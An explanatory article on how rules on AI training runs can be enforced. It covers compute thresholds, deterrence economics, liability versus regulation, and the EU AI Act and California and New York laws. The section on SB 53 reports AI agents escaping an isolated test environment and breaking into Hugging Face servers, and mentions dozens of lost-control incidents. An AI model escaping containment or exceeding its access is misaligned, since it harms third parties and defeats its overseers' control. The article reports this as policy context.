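# Blocking AI training runs in advance or punishing them afterwards: how rules on AI development can be enforced

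## What does it mean to stop a training run before it starts?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a huge amount of data, usually for weeks or months, and adjust a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The developer pays for these weights. When the run ends, they are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

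A government that wants to limit AI development might ban training runs above a certain size or require a permit for them. It can enforce either rule before a run starts or afterwards. Under access control, the state withholds something the developer needs to begin the run: the chips, the cloud service that rents them out, or the permission. Under penalties afterwards, the developer is able to start the run but faces a fine, a damages award or a prison sentence if it breaks the rule or causes harm.

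### What a run needs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Skilled staff put the three together. For compute, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) need tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's H100. They also need fast network links between the chips, cooling, and a great deal of electricity.

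Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest known site by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which equals 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A data centre often runs many jobs at once, so a building's size is only an upper limit on a run inside it and a poor guide to what the run actually uses.

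Runs have also become longer, with the training time of frontier language models growing about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. They have a natural limit of roughly nine months, because a developer facing a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

### How to count compute

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a run's total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, rather than its speed.

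There are two usual ways to work out the total, and the European Commission (2025) accepts both in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the design of the model. For many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

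A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The main threshold in the EU is 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and attaches extra duties. At 50% utilisation, the figure the Commission uses, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^26 in about 23. Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 in a day and a half if a single run could use the whole site at the same utilisation. The largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

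*The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports no agreed standard for what to include in the total, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which the model acquires its general abilities. The Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Developers' estimates may be off by 30% either way, so a run reported at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

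### Why rules fix on compute

A FLOP count can serve as a rough proxy for risk because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so reaching the same ability takes fewer FLOP each year. Some narrow models may also be dangerous at a small scale. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

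The other reason is practical. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into a model, because it has three properties:

- It is detectable. Large runs need large buildings and a lot of power, and only around 140 data centres of more than about 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it.
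- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers publish their speeds.

Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips, at least after publication, because they can be copied for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control researchers. Chips are also easier to control because their supply depends on a few companies. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

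Regulators could measure compute, but so far they have mostly relied on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's rules depend on figures that developers report themselves, as did the US executive order of 2023, which has since been revoked.

### From the first chip to the released model

Preparation for a training run begins well before the run itself. The developer buys chips or, more commonly, rents them from a cloud company. Engineers then link the chips into a cluster so that thousands can work on one problem. Next, the developer runs small experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, describes these as essential before a long and expensive run, because the developer wants to be sure of the method before committing to it.

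Once a training run starts, there is little to see from the outside. The site draws a lot of power for a long time, but Ansari notes that power consumption alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. Crossing the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is even harder to see, because the chips run just as they did before. The developer can predict the crossing, however, because allocating the chips takes planning. For this reason, the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run.

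Once the run ends, the company has the model's weights and can start using the model internally straight away. Staff usually go on to fine-tune it, which takes far less compute than pre-training. The public gets access later. In its estimates of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI assumes that companies use the research and training compute for a model several months before release. A company can release the model as an online service, keeping the weights on its own servers, or let anyone download the weights.

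### Three moments at which the law can step in

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out a general scheme for this kind of choice. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who takes action, and when. A later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003), distinguishes three moments at which the law can intervene.

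The law can intervene before an act, usually by making it impossible. Shavell's examples include fencing a reservoir to keep people from polluting it and refusing a nuclear power plant permission to operate. The law can also intervene after the act, whether or not it caused harm. For example, a hotel that opens without the required sprinklers pays a fine even if there is never a fire. Or the law can wait until harm occurs, as tort law does when it makes an injurer pay damages to a victim.

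Access control comes before the forbidden act, a fine for breaking a compute rule comes after the act, and damages come after the harm. The table assumes that the rule bans training above a threshold. If the rule banned only release, blocking a release would count as intervention before the act, even if training had finished months earlier.

| Stage of the run | Tools that act there | Moment, if the rule bans the run |
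| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer buys or rents chips | Export licence; refusal to sell; know-your-customer check, in which a cloud provider establishes who the customer is | Before the act |
| Engineers assemble the cluster | Inspection of data centres; limits on links between chips | Before the act |
| Staff launch the job | Permit to train; chips that need a signed digital code to run at full speed; injunction (a court order not to proceed) | Before the act, until the launch |
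| Total crosses the threshold | Cutting off chips or cloud service; order to stop; liability to a fine begins | During the act |
| Run ends and weights exist | Fine or criminal sentence; order to secure or delete the weights | After the act |
| Company uses the model internally | Fine; restrictions on use; damages if someone suffers harm | After the act or after harm |
| Company releases the model | Ban on release; fine; damages if someone suffers harm | After the act or after harm |

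The threshold row is awkward because, if the offence is exceeding a total, the developer has committed no offence on the first day of the run. Blocking the run at launch therefore means acting on a forecast of how large it will become. A legislature can get around this by also making an earlier step an offence, such as starting a large job without a permit or without telling the regulator. Shavell allows for this with the example of a person who brandishes a gun and then shoots it, where the law can respond to the brandishing to prevent the shot.

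Access control also relies partly on the threat of punishment. A chip seller often refuses an unlicensed customer because it would otherwise face a fine. The developer cannot train without the chips, whatever it thinks about penalties, but the threat of a fine has to deter the seller.

### Preventing, halting and withholding

People who talk about "stopping" AI development may have any of three aims, and a tool that serves one can be useless for another.

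Preventing a run means the job never starts and no new weights are created. Of the three, only prevention happens before the run starts.

Halting a run means interrupting it after it has started. Someone has to notice the run while it is still going, and on the figures above, a developer with enough chips could finish in days. A halt also leaves partly trained weights, and a developer who has saved a copy can resume training from that point on other machines.

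Preventing release allows the training run but restricts what happens to the resulting model. The law treats most other goods this way, and Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment to be part of any system for frontier AI, but they doubt that such rules are enough for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on comparatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves can steal unpublished weights. Some of the risks arise while the model is still inside the company, where it may have access to private code and even to its own weights. The EU's duties can miss this internal use because they are tied to placing a model on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, purely internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

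In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training (the fine-tuning stage) and inference (running a finished model). They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governance has to concentrate on inference, and tools aimed at training become less relevant. They expect control at that stage to be much more invasive, and perhaps impossible. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours preparing for a halt, but this argument depends only on the premise that model weights are easy to copy.

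A penalty can prevent a training run only by persuading the developer not to start it. As Shavell explains with the hotel's fine, the state tries to deter the act by threatening a sanction rather than preventing it directly. A fine that arrives after the weights exist, whatever its size, has not prevented that run, although it may discourage the next one. Whether the threat works depends on how likely the developer thinks the penalty is and whether the developer has enough to lose. Withholding chips prevents the run even if the threat fails, because the developer cannot train without them.

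## When is the threat of a penalty enough to prevent a run?

Economists assume that a developer deciding whether to break a rule compares what it would gain with what it can expect to lose. Much of this reasoning goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Gary Becker revived it in 1968, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, summarise the large literature that followed.

### The deterrence condition

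A fine deters an offence if

p × f > g

Here p is the probability that the state catches and punishes the offender, f is the fine, and g is what the offender gains by breaking the rule. If the state catches half of all offenders and fines them 100, the expected fine is 50, and anyone who would gain more than 50 breaks the rule. The condition applies to a "risk-neutral" offender, for whom a sure loss of 50 is as bad as an even chance of losing 100.

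For a training run, g is what the developer gains over its best lawful alternative. A developer that could earn $400 million from a smaller, lawful run and $500 million from a forbidden one gains only $100 million by breaking the rule.

Suppose a forbidden run is worth $500 million more to its developer than any lawful alternative, and the fine is $1 million. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, also limits penalties to $1 million.

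| Share of violations punished | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Fine needed to outweigh a $500 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1 million | More than $500 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | More than $1 billion |
| 10% | $100,000 | More than $5 billion |

A fine this small would not deter the developer even if the state punished every violation, because the developer would still end up $499 million ahead. An order to delete the weights would instead reduce g, provided the developer had not kept a copy.

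Polinsky and Shavell also work out which fine would be best for society as a whole, counting the offender's gain as a benefit. The answer is the harm divided by the probability of detection:

f = h / p

With this fine, the expected penalty is p × (h / p) = h, so a developer breaks the rule only if its gain is larger than the harm. If a run would cause $2 billion of harm on average and the state catches half of such runs, the fine should be $4 billion. A developer that would gain $500 million is then deterred, but one that would gain $3 billion goes ahead, which is the right outcome under the formula because the gain exceeds the harm.

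A legislature that wants no runs at all above its threshold would have to base the fine on what developers gain from a run. The fine would have to exceed g / p for the developer with the most to gain, and that developer knows its gain far better than the state does.

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the fine (p × f). Becker therefore argued that a state could save money on inspectors by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, up to the highest fine possible. But if every offender faces the same maximum fine, it doesn't deter them from doing more harm once they have decided to offend. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of someone who can release a little or a lot of a pollutant into a river. Likewise, a flat fine for crossing 10^26 FLOP gives a developer that has already crossed that line no reason to stop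 before 10^27. To deter larger runs, the fine would need to rise with the size of the run.

Mistakes also weaken the threat. If courts wrongly acquit a share a of the guilty developers they try and wrongly convict a share c of the innocent ones, the condition becomes

p × (1 − a − c) × f > g

Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because a developer that may be fined even if it obeys has less reason to obey. In the example above, where half of violations are detected, error rates of 10% in each direction raise the necessary fine from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. Courts could easily make such errors near a compute threshold because estimates of compute are rough.

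### Punishing the run or waiting for the harm

Damages, which are due only after harm, are a much weaker threat than these fines to anyone with limited assets. Shavell shows why with an example in which an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and brings the person who commits it a benefit of 50. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act.

If the law waits for the harm and then demands compensation, the person weighs the benefit of 50 against a 10% chance of losing whatever they own. They need assets of at least 500 for the threat to work, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the state instead imposes a certain fine of 100 for the act, assets of 50 are enough. (At exactly 500 or 50, the threat only just balances the benefit.)

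The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Suppose a run is worth $500 million to its developer and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain. Even if the victims always sued and won, damages would deter only a developer with at least $50 billion to lose. A fine for the run itself would deter a developer with at least $500 million to lose if the state caught every such run, or at least $1 billion if it caught half.

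Many frontier developers could pay a fine of that size, so the maximum set by law limits how much the threat deters them. A small company that rents its chips may have too little to lose for a penalty to deter it.

### Four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability with safety regulation. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. Regulation here includes both fines for dangerous acts and measures that make the acts impossible. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer has enough assets to pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each method costs to run. Shavell's later chapter illustrates all four factors.

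If officials cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, they have no good basis for setting a fine before anyone is hurt, and it makes more sense to charge the owner for any injury. But if officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of damages will not change what the users do. With training runs, the developer has most of the knowledge, because it has seen the results of its small experiments and knows what data and methods it plans to use. A compute threshold uses none of this information, so it treats careful and careless developers alike.

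Ability to pay matters most where accidents can be very large. A cinema fire or a nuclear accident could do far more damage than the owner could pay for, and Shavell suggests this is one reason such businesses must meet safety rules in advance.

The threat of damages is also weak if victims are unlikely to sue. A pedestrian hit by a car usually knows who was driving, whereas someone with cancer may never be able to trace it to a leak decades earlier. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company trained the model.

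Liability tends to cost less to administer, because courts get involved only when harm occurs. Shavell guesses that punishing all the everyday behaviour that might cause an accident would bring at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does now. Prevention can still cost less where a simple barrier is enough. Fencing a reservoir costs less than hiring guards to catch polluters, but putting a police officer in every car would be absurd. Very large training runs look more like the reservoir, because they are few and hard to hide.

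For severe harms from AI, then, only the developer's better knowledge clearly favours waiting. The other three considerations favour stepping in earlier.

### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court would award against it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. Owing $100,000 is no worse for this person than owing $30,000, because either debt would take everything the person has. The threat of damages therefore stops growing once the harm exceeds the person's assets.

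This leads people to take too little care and to engage in risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full. The second effect matters more for preventing a training run. For example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only what it has.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same reasoning to an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even worse. The essay proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. To have much effect, courts would have to impose them after a smaller accident, while the company still had money to lose.

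Insurance could help in principle, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to charge more for dangerous behaviour. But a company that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to buy full cover. If the person with $30,000 insures against the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. And if the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is, cover may make the customer less careful.

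Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore argues that the law should require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants a specialised insurer to cover just a few major developers, which would ideally own it together. A developer would not be able to use an insurer that it alone owned.

Insurers, however, have been moving away from covering AI-related damages. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damages from corporate policies.

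Prison is another possible threat to people whose company cannot pay. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using fines first, because they cost society less than prison, and turning to prison only when an offender's money runs out. The threat of prison could deter executives from a run that no affordable fine would prevent, but only if they expect prosecutors to catch and convict them.

### The debate over liability for AI

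Developers already face some liability under American tort law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt others or damage their property. A developer that fails to do so is negligent and may have to pay for the resulting harm. If courts applied strict liability, as they do to activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been.

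In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that liability should be central to AI governance, largely because people disagree so much about the risks. Officials who write a rule in advance have to decide how dangerous AI is and how much society should spend on reducing the danger. Experts disagree widely on both questions, so officials may write a rule that is much too lax or much too strict. Liability doesn't require agreement on either question. A developer that believes its model is safe can go ahead, and it pays nothing if it turns out to be right.

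Weil's other main argument is that liability makes use of what developers know. A company facing damages has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions, including ones that no regulator has thought of, and to keep looking after release. Under an approval system, a company has less reason to take further precautions once it has the regulator's approval.

For these purposes, Weil prefers strict liability to negligence, because under a negligence rule courts might never examine the decision to launch a run. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would check whether a company used established safety practices, but probably not whether it should have developed the system in the first place.

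Van der Merwe and colleagues see some of the same advantages. Courts can judge each case on its facts when technology changes quickly, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation. They point out that harm is difficult to trace, that a company can't pay more than its assets, and that some harms, such as election interference, do not easily translate into an injury that someone can sue over. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from investigating or recording risks, because the records could later help prove negligence.

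They also describe a problem with developers' judgement, similar to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. Suppose three developers are each considering a similar run that is worth $500 million to them and would cause $600 million of harm on average. The developers estimate the expected harm at $900 million, $600 million and $300 million. If all three expect to pay for whatever harm they cause, only the one that has most underestimated the harm, at $300 million, goes ahead.

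Trout expects overconfidence to be common in an industry with so many young, venture-backed companies, and says the race for market share also distorts their decisions. A fine for the run itself is less affected by this problem because the developer only has to judge its chances of getting caught, though it can be overconfident about that too.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add that prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to respond. Liability also leaves victims to bear the loss first and then seek compensation, which is difficult for people who cannot afford a lawyer. But preventing harm requires predicting it, and a rule for such a general technology may block a lot of harmless activity.

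Weil, writing for the research institute LawAI, supports liability but concedes that it is a poor way to pay for safety research, because the research benefits everyone and no single developer has enough reason to fund it.

Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the harm. Weil's argument is strong for fraud, data theft or property damage, where a developer can pay and victims can often be found, but much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. In both cases, liability puts a price on a run without forbidding it, so even a perfect system of damages would let a developer go ahead if the expected profit exceeded the expected harm.

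### Using both together

Most dangerous industries face both regulation and liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the reason is that each makes up for a weakness in the other. Companies in the model spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability r(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the combined cost of care and accidents:

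x + r(x) × h

A company that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

x + r(x) × q × min(h, y)

A company pays nothing if the victim doesn't sue, and it can never pay more than its assets. It therefore takes too little care unless a suit is certain and it can pay for all the harm.

The regulator, by contrast, does not know how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. When companies also face damages, the standard serves as a minimum, and the threat of damages pushes some of the more dangerous companies to go beyond it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without that threat.

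In Shavell's example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of liability.

| Company's assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool if the state uses only one | Best standard if it uses both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
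| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, using both a standard and liability is better than using either alone. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing because the threat of damages is too weak to make any company do more than the standard requires. The model therefore supports using both in general, but catastrophic risks from AI look most like the bottom row, because the possible harm far exceeds the developer's assets and it is uncertain whether a suit would succeed.

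In an extended version of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies do not. Regulation then becomes more attractive if companies underestimate the risk, and liability alone may be enough if they overestimate it.

Shavell assumes that no company can operate without meeting the standard, although he notes that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. For AI, a lot depends on how imperfect enforcement is, because regulation loses much of the advantage it has in the model if developers can easily get chips without permission.

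Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find a reason to combine regulation with liability even when companies can always pay and victims always sue, because a company cannot be sure how much care a court will later consider sufficient. Kolstad and colleagues explain in a 1987 working paper that extra care reduces the company's expected accident costs and also makes a finding of negligence less likely. A company that is only slightly unsure of the legal standard tends to take more care than is best for society, to avoid being found negligent. If it is very unsure, it takes too little care, because a little more would hardly change its chances in court.

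They gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. There is similar uncertainty about AI now, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the developers of general-purpose models.

A minimum standard set in advance can correct a shortfall in care, but it makes matters worse if companies are already taking too much. Where a standard helps, Kolstad and colleagues show that it should normally be lower than the level of care that is best for society, because the threat of a lawsuit will push companies above it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later completed the argument. For compute rules, this suggests that a regulator should block fewer runs than it would if nobody could sue, at least where the possible harm is small enough for developers to pay for.

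Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, following safety standards should sometimes protect a company from lawsuits entirely. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more cautious, because this protection would reduce the incentive to do better than the standard. A compute threshold would be an especially poor basis for it, since staying below the threshold is weak evidence of how carefully a developer has trained its model.

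## What can today's AI laws do before a run begins?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States lets an official refuse a developer permission to train a model. The laws mostly require developers to notify a regulator, publish safety plans and report accidents, with fines for those that don't comply. Two bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026 would go further. SB 27 would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on research, and AB 1 would let a state agency suspend a training run.

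| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Can anyone refuse permission to train? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No |
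| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Department of Commerce | None in the order itself | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A company's signature | Nobody | None | No |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced | $1 billion a year on frontier research and a model above 10^25 FLOP | Attorney General | $1 million or a share of global revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | No, but it would cap research compute |

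### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers should estimate their compute in advance, the two weeks can begin before the run does. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to report it but could start training without waiting for a reply. It could also argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagreed, the developer would take on extra duties but could still carry on training.

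Those duties are to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission's guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of the model's life, so a developer that plans to sell the model has to think about risk during training. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and a company training a model purely for research would mostly fall outside it.

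The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These measures can take a model off the market, but they leave the weights on the developer's servers.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine would be €600 million. That is more than the $500 million gain in the earlier example of a forbidden run, but the AI Act does not forbid the run. The company would be fined for failing to notify the Commission or to manage the risks. If it did both, it could train the model without being fined.

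The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. As MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) explains, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

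Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company that breaks its own plan or fails to report a serious incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

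*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objects that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments and that the state has no emergency powers. The group also says SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

Legislators had considered a stronger version. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes they made to meet opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

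In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, which this one did not. It also requires reports in some cases where a model deceives its developer. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold for a report.

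Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, relying on older laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 per unfair-competition violation from each of two defendants. The complaint also mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

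California's suit against OpenAI concerns development. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Attorney General's office is still monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

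### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

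From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Even the original ban would have applied only to releasing a model.

### A revoked order and a voluntary accord

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total compute. In 2024 the department proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter on runs planned for the next six months. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

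The order did not let the department veto a run, and it set no penalty of its own. It relied on the Defense Production Act, under which someone who wilfully refuses to supply information can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The order would have helped enforcement mainly by giving the department advance notice of runs that may last only days.

The federal government now relies on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

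A company does not break the law by missing these dates. Breaking a public promise may still carry some legal risk, since Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's safety statements were deceptive.

### SB 27: a cap on research compute

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit development itself. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it mainly to slow "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs.

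*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. Both would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

- **Compute cap:** A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development. This includes training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research.
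- **Deployment lag:** For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the developer could not use the model to automate its own frontier research. It could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank. If legislators set the cap at 40%, a developer with compute equal to a million H100s could use 400,000 of them for research. If it put them all into one training run at 50% utilisation, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The cap limits how fast the developer can train but not how large a run can be. The developer could also raise its limit by buying more chips.

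From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could further limit the pace of development or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the agency would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

SB 27 regulates development, but the state would enforce it mainly through penalties afterwards. Developers wouldn't need official approval before starting a training run. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction or a daily fine. The fine could reach $1 million or a percentage of the developer's global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill doesn't yet give the percentage. At 0.1%, a company with annual revenue of $30 billion could owe $30 million a day.

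At the lower figure of $1 million a day, a single violation lasting from 1 April 2027 to 1 October 2028 would cost a developer $549 million. If the developer gained $500 million from the violation, the penalty would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above 91%. It is unlikely to think so, because independent verification of developers' reports would not start until October 2028. Until then, as Lifland and colleagues point out, the regulator would have no power to audit them.

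### Checking how developers use their compute

SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research, reducing risks and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. A cap on compute use is hard to enforce unless someone can check these reports.

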